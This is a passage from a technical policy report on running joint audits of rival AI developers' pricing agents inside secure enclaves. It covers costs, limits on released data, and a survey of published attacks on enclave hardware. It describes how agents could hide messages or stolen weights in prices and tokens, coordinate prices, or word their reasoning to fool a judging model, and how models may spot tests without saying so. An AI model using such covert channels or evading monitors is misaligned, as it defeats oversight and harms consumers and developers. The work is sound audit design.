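The full three-developer audit requires 7,830 runs of about 20,000 tokens, or 156.6 million tokens in total. Each of the three servers would generate a third of them, 52.2 million. A rough estimate also needs some assumptions:

- A trillion-weight model runs at 433 tokens per second without protection. That is half the speed of Qwen3.5-397B on eight B200s with 32 simultaneous requests.
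- Protection reduces the speed by 25 percent, to 325 tokens per second.
- The servers are idle for half the rental period, while agents wait for one another or staff fix problems.
- Renting a B200 costs $5 an hour. This is an assumed price, and the bill rises or falls in proportion to it.

Each server would then work for about 45 hours, and the auditor would rent it for about 89:

3 servers × 8 GPUs × 89.2 hours × $5 ≈ $10,700

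The same servers would cost about $8,000 without enclaves, so the enclaves add roughly $2,700. Other assumptions affect the cost more. Each row of the table changes only one of them.

| Change | Estimated bill |
|---|---|
| Protection costs 3 percent of speed | $8,300 |
| GPU rental costs $10 an hour | $21,400 |
| Servers are idle 80 percent of the time | $26,800 |
| Agents reread all earlier text at every turn | $51,000 |
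| Each server handles one market at a time | $149,000 |
| Agents write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply | $332,000 |

The rereading estimate assumes an average of 6,000 tokens of instructions and past prices at every turn, read at about 12,300 tokens per second. The auditor can avoid most of this rereading by keeping the KV cache in GPU memory during a run. Moving the cache to CPU memory between turns would be a poor substitute, because the data would have to travel over the slow encrypted path.

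Running one market at a time would separate the runs most completely, but it would waste GPU capacity. In the B200 benchmark, protected MiniMax-M2.7 generated 177 tokens per second for one request and 2,449 for 32 simultaneous requests, about 14 times as many. Running several markets at once in one enclave is much cheaper, but the parties then have to rely on the software to keep the runs separate.

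Long reasoning would increase the number of tokens 31-fold. Three servers would need about 115 days, so finishing in 20 days would take 18 servers. The cost would probably be somewhat lower than the table suggests, because encryption slows longer replies less.

These estimates cover only GPU rental. NVIDIA allows free use of its protected mode for research and proofs of concept but requires a licence for production, so a regular audit service would also have to pay for a licence that a first trial might not need.

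Staff and legal costs are extra and could easily be larger. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, two engineers working for three months to adapt one developer's inference software would cost $120,000, not including code review or contract negotiation.

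## Limiting what leaves the facility

However well the enclaves work, the audit has to release something, and anything it releases reveals a little about the models and the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building security checks into AI hardware, which would guarantee to both sides that only the final result of an evaluation passes between them. This is about as strict as a useful test can be, though even a final result can reveal secret information.

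Suppose B wants to learn the auditor's secret price limit. It could submit an agent that picks a random price between 105 and 130 at the start of each run and keeps to it. When both sellers are copies of B, one copy matches the other's price. If the auditor then reports that 40 percent of those runs were above the limit, the limit is probably about 120. B would get a bad score, so it might try this only with a version it didn't plan to sell. The auditor can make what B learns useless by changing the limit for every audit.

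### From one verdict to activations

Egress is everything that leaves the protected environment, from scores to logs. The table lists what the full market audit could release, from least to most risky. The middle column gives the most secret information someone could smuggle out in each release.

| What leaves | Most it can carry | What the auditor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail for the whole audit | 1 bit | Say which line-up failed |
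| Number of coordinated runs in each of the 18 line-ups | 158 bits | See how prices moved, or notice behaviour the scoring didn't anticipate |
| A yes or no for every run | About 1 KB | The same, though it can see which runs to investigate |
| Every quote and every choice of seller | About 3.3 MB | Read the agents' messages or stated reasons |
| Every token the agents write | About 333 MB | Detect what a model computes without writing it down |
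| Activations from one layer of each model | About 2.6 TB | See what happens in the other layers |

The quotes row assumes whole-number prices with 256 possible values. The last row assumes that each layer represents a token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, which is plausible for a large model.

A single verdict may be enough for a regulator that only has to approve or refuse the agents, but a developer that fails would not know what to fix. The line-up scores would show that B and C coordinate when A is the buyer. The auditor needs the quotes to see whether B and C punish each other's price cuts, and it needs the system prompts, or an answer about them, to find a 30 percent markup rule.

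Withholding activations also has a drawback. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to internals because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The argument is sound, although Apollo Research would benefit from such access.

### How much of a model fits into the transcripts

A model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens needs 17 bits to specify one of them, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A token therefore can't carry more than 17 bits, and for the whole audit the limit is:

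7,830 runs × 20,000 tokens × 17 bits ≈ 2.66 billion bits ≈ 333 MB

That is about 0.03 percent of a model that takes up 1 terabyte. Doubling the vocabulary would add only one bit per token.

B's agents write only a third of the text, so an attacker who took control of B's enclaves and used every token to encode stolen weights would get 111 MB per audit. Copying the whole model would take about 9,000 audits, or half as many if the weights were compressed to 4 bits each. If the agents wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply and the audit released all of it, the attacker would get about 10 GB per audit, or 1 percent of the model.

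The limit also disappears if the auditor can export raw activations. For a single layer, B's share of the last row in the table is about 855 GB, nearly the size of the model.

Some secrets are much smaller than the weights. The key that decrypts the weights on the host's disks is typically 256 bits long, which fits into 16 tokens. If the attacker hid the key in a reply, a dishonest host could decrypt the entire model. B should therefore give the key to a separate loading program that erases it before the first run, so the inference program never has access to it.

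A system prompt of 1,000 words also fits easily, at under 3 KB. The agent's behaviour can also reveal what the prompt says without anyone copying it out. For example, a transcript in which B quotes 130 when its cost is 100, and 117 when its cost is 90, reveals the 30 percent markup. A limit on file size wouldn't prevent this, because the prices are what the auditor wanted to see.

### Imitating a model from its outputs

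A rival can also train its own model on B's replies. The rival already has a working model, so it needs only enough examples from B to change how that model behaves, not a terabyte. The full transcripts would contain about 1.04 million quotes from B as a seller, each with the price history that led to it.

These examples could well be enough to imitate how B sets prices, which may be what a competing seller wants. They wouldn't reproduce B's general abilities, because they all concern the same batch of goods.

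In a joint test, some of this material reaches rivals without leaving the facility. B's model has to read C's prices to respond to them, so C's outputs end up in B's enclave. If B then gets its own agent's logs, it also gets C's prices. Removing the incoming messages from the logs isn't enough, because B's hidden reasoning may repeat their contents. The manifest should therefore treat a developer's own logs as an output that needs its rivals' consent.

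A model's output can also be used to attack a rival's model. If sellers could send free text, C's agent might write a message that got the buyer's model to reveal its system prompt in a reply, which C's model would then read. The market prevents most such attacks by letting sellers submit only a price.

Even prices can carry hidden messages. A price from 100.00 to 200.00 has 10,001 possible values to two decimal places, so a seller could send up to 332 bytes to its rival over 200 rounds. Rounding prices to whole numbers halves that capacity, but it removes the last-digit signals that the auditor may want to study. A test with fixed messages also can't show how the agents would behave in an open negotiation.

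### Caps, formats and delayed transcripts

The market program can refuse to release more than an agreed number of bits. The parties should count bits across all audits, because a per-session limit does little if someone can request another session every day. Tlaie and Farrell discuss bandwidth limits and also warn that someone could extract a model through repeated queries.

A fixed format makes the cap easier to check. For each line-up, the program would release one whole number from 0 to 435 and reject anything else, including comments and error messages. Error messages need particular attention because they often include the data that caused the fault.

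Transcripts are harder to limit without making them useless. The auditor could ask for a random sample, such as 78 of the 7,830 runs, which would contain at most 3.3 MB. An unexpected behaviour that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 98 percent chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but one that occurs in 1 percent of runs has only a 54 percent chance. It might be better to take half the sample from runs that the scoring program flagged.

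The paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way for a verifier to check what a developer's computers have been doing without receiving the records in advance. The developer keeps the records and gives the verifier only signed hashes of them. The verifier can later demand a random subset of the records, which the developer must enter into a secure environment for examination.

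In the market, the enclave could publish a hash of each transcript and keep the transcripts encrypted. Releasing them after a delay would protect the developers further. If B replaces its model every few months, a transcript from last year is less useful to C, but it is also less useful to a regulator, given how much the results of Andon Labs' vending game changed within weeks.

The enclaves should clear their memory between runs, erase their keys at the end, and delete temporary files and anything else the parties haven't agreed to keep. Attestation can show that the approved program includes these deletions, but no signature can prove that nobody copied the data first. Delayed transcripts are exempt from these deletions, so the manifest has to specify who holds their key and when the key expires.

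### What differential privacy would cost

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record in the data. The usual method is to add random noise to the result. A procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, because the results with and without the record are harder to tell apart.

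If the auditor bases each run on a different company's real purchasing record, changing one record can change a line-up's count of coordinated runs by at most one. The auditor then only needs to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak). The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε runs.

| ε | One record can multiply a result's probability by at most | Typical error in the rate from 435 runs | Runs per line-up to tell 5% from 10% |
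|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | None added | 435 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 percentage points | 462 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 percentage points | About 1,360 |

Setting ε to 1 protects privacy with little loss of accuracy. At 0.1, a true rate of 5 percent could easily come out as 2 or 8 percent, and restoring the test's power would take about 24,500 runs for all 18 line-ups. Publishing a second noisy result from the same runs would weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up.

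This noise protects the companies whose records the auditor used, but not B's model. Replacing the model could change all 435 runs in a line-up, so hiding its influence would require noise 435 times as large. With ε at 1, that noise would have a standard deviation of 615 runs, more than the line-up contains. It would also hide how B's model behaves, which the audit is meant to show.

### Letting a model read the secrets

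Another option is to put a separate language model inside an enclave, let it read the sensitive material and release only its answer to an agreed question. In the market, this model could read both sellers' system prompts and hidden reasoning and report whether either seller planned to keep their prices aligned.

The model might repeat what it read, though. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He built and tested two defences in September 2026. They first trained the model to keep secrets even while an adversary altered its activations to provoke a leak. A second model then checked every answer for secrets, and the system rewrote any answer it flagged before releasing it. The model always generated a fixed number of tokens so that its response time wouldn't reveal the length of the answer.

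In the first experiment, Duddu and He asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about private documents containing names, places and dates that the models were not supposed to reveal. They used prompts designed to extract these secrets and indirect questions that asked for a description or a spelling. The table compares each model with neither defence and with both. Paraphrasing a secret counts as a leak, and the answer score measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

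| Model | Leaks under attack | Leaks to indirect questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% → 3% | 64% → 2% | 0.637 → 0.624 |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% → 1% | 49% → 5% | 0.813 → 0.804 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 2% | 66% → 3% | 0.731 → 0.714 |

The models scored 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points lower on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Producing an answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, checking it took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took 29.4 seconds. Those delays would be tolerable for a few questions at the end of an audit.

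A second experiment more closely resembled comparing B's and C's prompts. Each model read several parties' private lists and had to name only the categories that the lists had in common. The defences hardly changed the scores of two of the models but lowered gemma-2-9b's from 0.778 to 0.638.

The third experiment addressed a subtler leak, in which a model opens only the records relevant to a question and the host may learn something by seeing which ones. Duddu and He made the model read every record in the same order, which cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63 to 5 percent. The work grows with the number of records, and they call the method prohibitive above 100,000. The market has only 7,830 transcripts, but each is much longer than the passages in the experiment.

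The reported leak rates are probably too low. Duddu and He used software to identify the sensitive items, and they acknowledge that leaks of anything it missed weren't counted. They also used Qwen3-8B both to check the answers and to judge whether paraphrased secrets had got through, so it may have missed the same leaks in both roles. Even a 3 percent leak rate matters if an attacker can keep asking, because 23 attempts, if independent, would give a roughly even chance of at least one success.

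Fixing the format of answers therefore adds useful protection. If the gate accepts only yes or no, each answer can reveal at most one bit of information, whatever the model has read.

The reader model's yes or no can still be wrong. In the government institutes' joint exercise, automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in about a quarter of cases. B might also have its agent write reasoning that persuades the reader model that nothing is wrong. If the reader is an open model, B can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that works. Keeping the reader secret makes this harder, but then B can't check that the yes or no doesn't encode something else. The parties could instead take a majority vote among several models from different suppliers.

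B also needs a way to challenge a false accusation without publishing its secrets. It could submit further evidence to the enclave, or propose a follow-up question for the auditor to approve. The enclave should record every appeal, because otherwise B could keep submitting small changes until one reversed the verdict.

### Pour Demain's design for reading internals

For questions that require activations or gradients, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a way to analyse a model's internals inside the enclave and published it as a white paper. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, whose enclaves Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in the design.

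The design gives the auditor four operations:

- recording activations
- steering the model by changing them
- seeing which "experts" handle each token, in models that use only some of their parts at a time
- calculating gradients with respect to the input

Further controls restrict and monitor what the auditor can export. In the activation test for last-digit signals, for example, the auditor's code could compare the activations inside the enclave and release only one number for the difference. Keeping the activations inside would protect B's rivals as well as B, since activations can reveal the text a model was reading, including C's quotes.

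Pour Demain tested the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs and vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI. Enclave protection slowed the model by 33.4 percent with the tool attached, compared with 6.7 percent during ordinary inference. The slowdown is larger with the tool because it copies activations as each layer runs, which prevents the processor from sending a whole step's recorded commands at once. The processor sends them separately instead, and encryption delays each one.

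The percentages leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for another model:

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| Recorded commands turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s |
| vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

Reading internals in an enclave therefore took about 4.9 times as long as ordinary inference outside one. At that ratio, using the tool throughout the market audit would raise the $8,000 bill for unprotected servers to about $39,000. An auditor would more likely use it on a few selected runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that keeping the recorded commands for layers the auditor isn't examining would recover some of the speed.

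They report that Pour Demain also demonstrated the access controls, but they give no results from attempts to extract a model through them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a very similar architecture, says the enclaves are ready for production but the layer for examining internals still needs to be built and tested. According to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), Alejandro Tlaie Boria did the research at Pour Demain and now leads OpenMined's work on AI audits. He was due to present the research in Brussels in November, along with a proposal for a European pilot.

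## What the parties must still trust and how the protection has failed

A cap on what leaves the facility helps only if nobody can read the enclaves from outside. Since the autumn of 2025, researchers have published at least six attacks on the server enclaves that a joint audit would use. Four require someone to open the machine, and two need only software.

### What stays on trust after the hashes match

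Even if the three models are about to run at a neutral host and every hash matches the manifest, B still depends on the people and parts in this table when it releases the key to its weights. The other parties depend on them too.

| Who or what they trust | What a failure could expose | Whose secrets | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Anything sent to an unprotected machine that has a valid report | Everyone's | Probably not, because the signature would be genuine |
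| Closed firmware | An enclave's memory, or a false measurement | Everyone with an enclave on that type of chip | Only once someone finds the flaw |
| Attestation service | Anything sent to a machine with revoked keys or known flaws | Everyone who relies on the service | A party that runs its own checks might |
| Cloud operator | The timing of messages and memory use, or more if the machine has an unpatched flaw | Mostly the auditor's and developers' text | They would notice a stopped test but not eavesdropping |
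| Physical site | Weights, prompts and the test | Everyone's | Guards or cameras might catch it, but attestation might not |
| Code reviewers | Whatever the approved code can reach | Usually the test and rivals' quotes | A later review could find the fault but not show whether anyone had used it |
| Shared software | Everything that passes through it | Everyone's | When the maintainers publish a fix, perhaps much later |

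Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, finds the chip maker's keys the hardest of these to accept. Anyone who held the keys, or could certify new ones, could in principle produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. The analysis came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

Checking a report often involves the maker too. For an NVIDIA GPU, the checking software uses NVIDIA's online services to check whether the chip's certificates are still valid and to look up its expected measurements, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025).

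Reviewers can approve every line of code and still miss a setting that changes how the software behaves but isn't part of the measurement. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave system in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized such settings. In the market, a start-up option that turned on detailed logging could copy every quote to the host's disk without changing the hash.

The method of connecting to an enclave can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which the market's broker could use to check each enclave as it connects. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, but none stopped an attacker from diverting data to a compromised machine after the client had verified a genuine one.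 The flaw affected WhatsApp's private AI service, among others.

### Attacks that need access to the machine

An ordinary processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so an enclave's encrypted data constantly travels over wires on the motherboard. Early enclaves covered only a few hundred megabytes, so strong encryption was practical. Server enclaves may have to cover a terabyte or more, and their makers gave up two protections to keep them fast.

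One was randomness in the encryption. Without it, the same data in the same place always encrypts to the same result. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when it repeats, which can be enough to work out a key. The other was freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads the latest data, not an old copy.

Attackers exploit these gaps with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven announced one such attack, Battering RAM, which used a device costing less than 50 euros. The researchers say the device turns malicious only later, at the flip of a switch (The Hacker News, 2025), so a check made when the enclave starts would miss it. Battering RAM works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD did not appear concerned, because the attack requires physical access.

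*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could sign a report for any software running on any computer. A dishonest host could use such a report to persuade B to send its decryption key to a machine with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads unprotected. They borrowed a valid report from a GPU elsewhere, so they didn't have to break into one. This worked because NVIDIA's reports weren't tied to a particular enclave on the main processor (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). One of the systems they defeated this way was dstack, which Cove's developers used for their confidential benchmark.

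The chip makers replied that their enclaves are not meant to prevent such attacks. Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk. The position is consistent, but it leaves the parties to protect the building themselves.

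In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that an attacker could also change what an enclave does. Their device makes the memory discard updates, so the processor continues with old data. On Intel's TDX enclaves, they copied a victim enclave's memory and then restored the copy. The victim kept running, and its attestation did not change. They also gave a rogue enclave the measurement of a legitimate one.

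After Battering RAM, Intel (2025) had pointed customers to an optional, stronger memory mode. That mode would stop DDRop from reading another party's enclave, but it wouldn't stop the forged measurement, which may be all a dishonest host needs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that DDRop is also harder to spot than earlier DDR5 devices, which had to slow the memory down.

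### Attacks that guards can't stop

Two attacks on AMD's enclaves became widely known in November 2026, and neither requires physical access to the server. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes both.

In the Mior attack, a host that controls the start-up firmware and the hypervisor can leave some of the enclave's protections switched off. The team from ETH Zurich used this to read and change an enclave's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they made a malicious enclave report a harmless one's measurement. They tried the attack on only one processor but consider two earlier generations potentially affected.

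Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key, which is the kind of secret B would send to unlock its weights. They had altered the test machine to pause at the right moment, though they say a real attacker could use another technique.

AMD has fixes for both, dated 12 August, but customers get them through the server makers. AMD planned to send those companies the Skyfall update in November and the Mior update in December. An audit on AMD machines should therefore wait for both updates, and the parties should refuse reports from unpatched machines.

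A dishonest host would still be a problem with Intel's hardware. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX enclave uses. AMD considers such side channels already known and outside the scope of what its own enclaves protect against.

| Attack | Products | Access and equipment | What it broke | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief physical access; under 50 euros | Secrets, and Intel attestation keys | Out of scope; Intel suggests its stronger memory mode on newer chips |
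| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; NVIDIA's attestation | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Secrets and attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope. NVIDIA: physical controls reduce the risk |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the server's software; $159 of parts | Freshness on all three; secrets and attestation on TDX | The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing |
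| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | Secrets and attestation | Fix due to reach server makers in December |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Secrets | Fix due to reach server makers in November |

The sixth attack, WireTap, was an earlier version of TEE.fail for DDR4.

### How well the GPU itself holds up

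NVIDIA's GPU enclaves are harder to study because most of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, traced the traffic between a protected H100 and the main processor. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the host could follow their status and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal how much data was moving.

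None of this exposed a model's weights. But the researchers couldn't examine the route that carries the weights into the GPU, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting more of the surrounding information.

*Confidential LLM Inference* points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, while the Blackwell generation does. The H100's memory is still hard to attack because it sits in the same package as the GPU's processor, and Gu and colleagues warn that probing it would probably destroy the chip. The CPU is an easier target. B's weights pass through its enclave on the way to the GPU, so an attacker who breaks that enclave can get them without breaking the GPU's.

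### Whether guarded premises are enough

Several services that TEE.fail defeated let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid report. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin. The parties to a joint audit are in a much better position because they can visit the building that houses the hardware.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in secure locations. Before the market audit, representatives of all four parties could inspect the servers, record each chip's identity and lock the cages. A key stolen from another machine would then be useless. Each NVIDIA GPU also has its own certificate, so the list could include the GPUs, which would make it harder to use a report from another machine.

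The parties would have to watch the servers from then on. They would also need to consider tampering before delivery, since De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer or a modified memory module in transit. A visual inspection might find an interposer but miss a modified module. Buying memory separately and choosing modules at random would make this tampering harder.

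With these precautions, enclaves arguably protect weights well enough against commercial rivals. To steal B's weights, C would have to bribe someone with access, avoid the cameras and gain control of the server's software, and it would risk a ruinous lawsuit. Goodin reports that the large cloud companies' defences make a TEE.fail-style attack significantly harder. Gloria Z calls the security problems "numerous and fixable" and expects demand for private AI services to give companies a reason to fix them.

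That optimism doesn't extend to using today's enclaves in a treaty between states. A government under inspection may own the building, have access to the machines beforehand and put pressure on the chip makers. Gloria Z considers current enclaves unacceptably vulnerable to such an adversary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists resistance to tampering, possibly by states, as an open challenge. Even a well-run cloud company might have to attack its own customers' enclaves under a court order, though Goodin says it is unclear whether governments could compel this.

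Whether guarded enclaves at a neutral host are enough depends on who the adversary is. Price coordination is a commercial question, but three frontier models in one building would interest a foreign intelligence service whatever the test was about. The parties should therefore consider outside attackers as well as one another when they judge the risk. Enclaves seem reasonable for older or smaller models. For the most valuable ones, each developer should probably keep its weights at its own site, and the auditor should plan to retire the test.

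### Network taps and isolated sites

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya at MIRI, describes a design that avoids relying on enclaves. The design is for an agreement between rival states, where neither side would trust the other's chips or a commercial supplier's.

Simple devices called network taps would record the traffic entering and leaving a developer's AI servers. The developer would keep the records and hand over only signed hashes. It would then load a random sample, chosen by the verifier, into a site with no outside connection. Computers there would repeat the calculations, compare the results with the record and release only an answer in an agreed format.

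Each side would protect itself with hardware it trusts. Several small processors from different supply chains would calculate each hash, so one compromised chip couldn't falsify it undetected. Guards, cameras and surprise inspections would protect the wiring. The design needs physical security as much as an enclave does, but it doesn't depend on a secret key inside one company's chip.

Cankaya relies on deterrence instead of making cheating impossible. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

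chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a clean result is worth $10 million to B and exposure would cost it $50 million, any chance of detection above 20 percent should deter B. If B used a better-behaved model for a tenth of its replies, checking three random replies would catch it 27 percent of the time.

Repeating a calculation shows whether B used the right model, but not whether someone copied the weights, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. A mismatch between the original and repeated results can have an innocent cause, such as a memory error, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

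The bigger drawback for the market is that B would keep a readable record of its own traffic, including the auditor's prompts. Taps could help show that B ran the agreed model, but they wouldn't hide the test from B. To hide it, the parties would have to run the whole audit in the isolated site, with both B's weights and the auditor's test inside. Enclaves have faults too, but they are already on sale, while this design is still a working draft that Cankaya hopes critics will improve before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

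### Using several makers' chips

Repeating the audit on different makers' hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely.

Let p be the chance that an attacker breaks any one platform during the audit. If the platforms fail independently and the audit runs on k of them, the chance that the attacker can forge every result is pᵏ. The chance that at least one platform leaks is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With an invented p of 5 percent, the figures are:

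| Platforms | Attacker can forge every result | At least one platform leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Real platforms don't fail independently. Xu and colleagues argue that different makers' enclaves tend to have different weaknesses, and Mior fits this pattern because it exploits the way AMD's chips start up. But TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD. A second platform adds no protection against forgery if the same attack works on both. The frontier-size servers also all use NVIDIA GPUs, so changing the main processor would replace only part of the hardware.

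Xu and colleagues' Teedao system avoids the extra leaks by splitting secrets between platforms, as the messaging service Signal does with users' recovery secrets. Ordinary multi-party computation is already too slow for the market's models, and computing on the split secrets took slightly longer still, by less than 18 percent. B could still split its stored decryption key, but would have to reassemble it in one enclave to run the model.

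A compromise that takes less computation is to repeat only the scoring. The market enclave could send encrypted transcripts to another maker's enclave, which would recalculate the scores without receiving the weights. This would detect a false score but not a false transcript. It would also avoid the small price changes that can occur when a model runs on different chips.

### Which adversaries current protection can stop

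| Adversary | Likely route | Is current protection enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Curious rival taking part in the audit | Hides data in its agent's prices or logs | Probably, with separate enclaves, reviewed code and capped outputs |
| Dishonest host | Opens the machines or exploits an unpatched flaw | No, unless the other parties help guard the servers and refuse outdated firmware |
| Insider, such as a technician | Installs a small device during a brief visit | Probably, if nobody can reach the servers alone and technicians can't control their software |
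| State | Compels the host or chip maker, or tampers with the servers before delivery | No |

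## Who could host the facility and on what terms rivals could join

Enclaves can't reliably stop a dishonest host, so the developers have to choose the host carefully. But they don't have to trust one organisation with everything. One can run the machines, another can design and score the test, and a third can publish the result.

The Gemini pilot divided the work roughly this way, although Google was both the host and the developer under test. A host that only runs the machines can still stop a test, but it can't choose the price limit or hold back an embarrassing line-up.

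If the developers keep their models at their own sites, the host has to provide only one ordinary server for the market program. If the weights move to a shared building, the host also has to provide the three GPU servers and guarded premises.

### Six candidates

The table gives a rough judgement of how each candidate would do as host of a shared building.

| Host | Independence | Security | Computing | Expertise in testing | Legal authority | Funding | Would foreign developers accept it? |
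|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating developer | None | Strong | Ample | Strong | Contract only | Easy | Very unlikely |
| Cloud company | Weak if it builds models or owns part of a developer | Strong | Ample | Mixed | Contract only | Fees | Depends on its home country |
| Nonprofit auditor (AVERI, METR) | Fairly good, with social and financial ties | Limited | Has to rent it | Strong | Contract only | Grants or fees | Possibly |
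| Consortium (MLCommons, Frontier Model Forum) | Weak if developers govern it | Has to buy it in | Has to rent it | Good at common methods | Membership rules | Dues | MLCommons possibly |
| Government institute | Good towards companies, less so towards its own government | Potentially the strongest | Moderate | Strong | Mostly voluntary agreements | Taxes | Allies' developers, probably |
| International body | Best in principle | Not built | Not built | Would have to borrow staff | Needs a treaty | Member states | More likely than for any other host |

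A participating developer is the easiest host to rule out because it would have physical access to its rivals' weights. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have a milder form of the same problem, since they all develop models and each owns part of Anthropic or OpenAI. A smaller company that rents out GPUs and has no stake in a developer would be a better host, although it might depend on one of the developers for much of its revenue.

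The auditor should meet stricter rules than the facility's host. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), which has more than 100 signatories, lists three minimum tests of independence: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no reward should depend on what it finds. The Frontier Model Forum does not qualify as an auditor because its members are the developers themselves, but it could draft a standard contract or message format for others to use.

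METR, a nonprofit, has come closest to testing several developers' models together. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, so it had access to four rivals' unreleased models during the same month. The report's summary describes a study of the risks from agents used inside each company and doesn't mention running one company's model against another's.

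Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

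A joint audit weakens this objection in one way and strengthens it in another. If Anthropic withdrew, METR would still have the other developers' cooperation, so no single company could end the relationship. But the auditor's friendships at one company would matter more, because they could bias it against that company's rivals. B, for example, would want to know whether the people scoring its agent had lived with C's engineers.

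AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the operating conditions of independent evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they test. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. This gap matters little when an evaluator tests one company, but in a joint audit it would let one developer control the organisation that scores its rivals. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The parties could close these gaps in their own contract, and could have two auditors score the same encrypted transcripts separately.

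Security is the other weakness of a small nonprofit. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation of this kind could reasonably run the market program, but it would be harder to justify letting it store three developers' weights.

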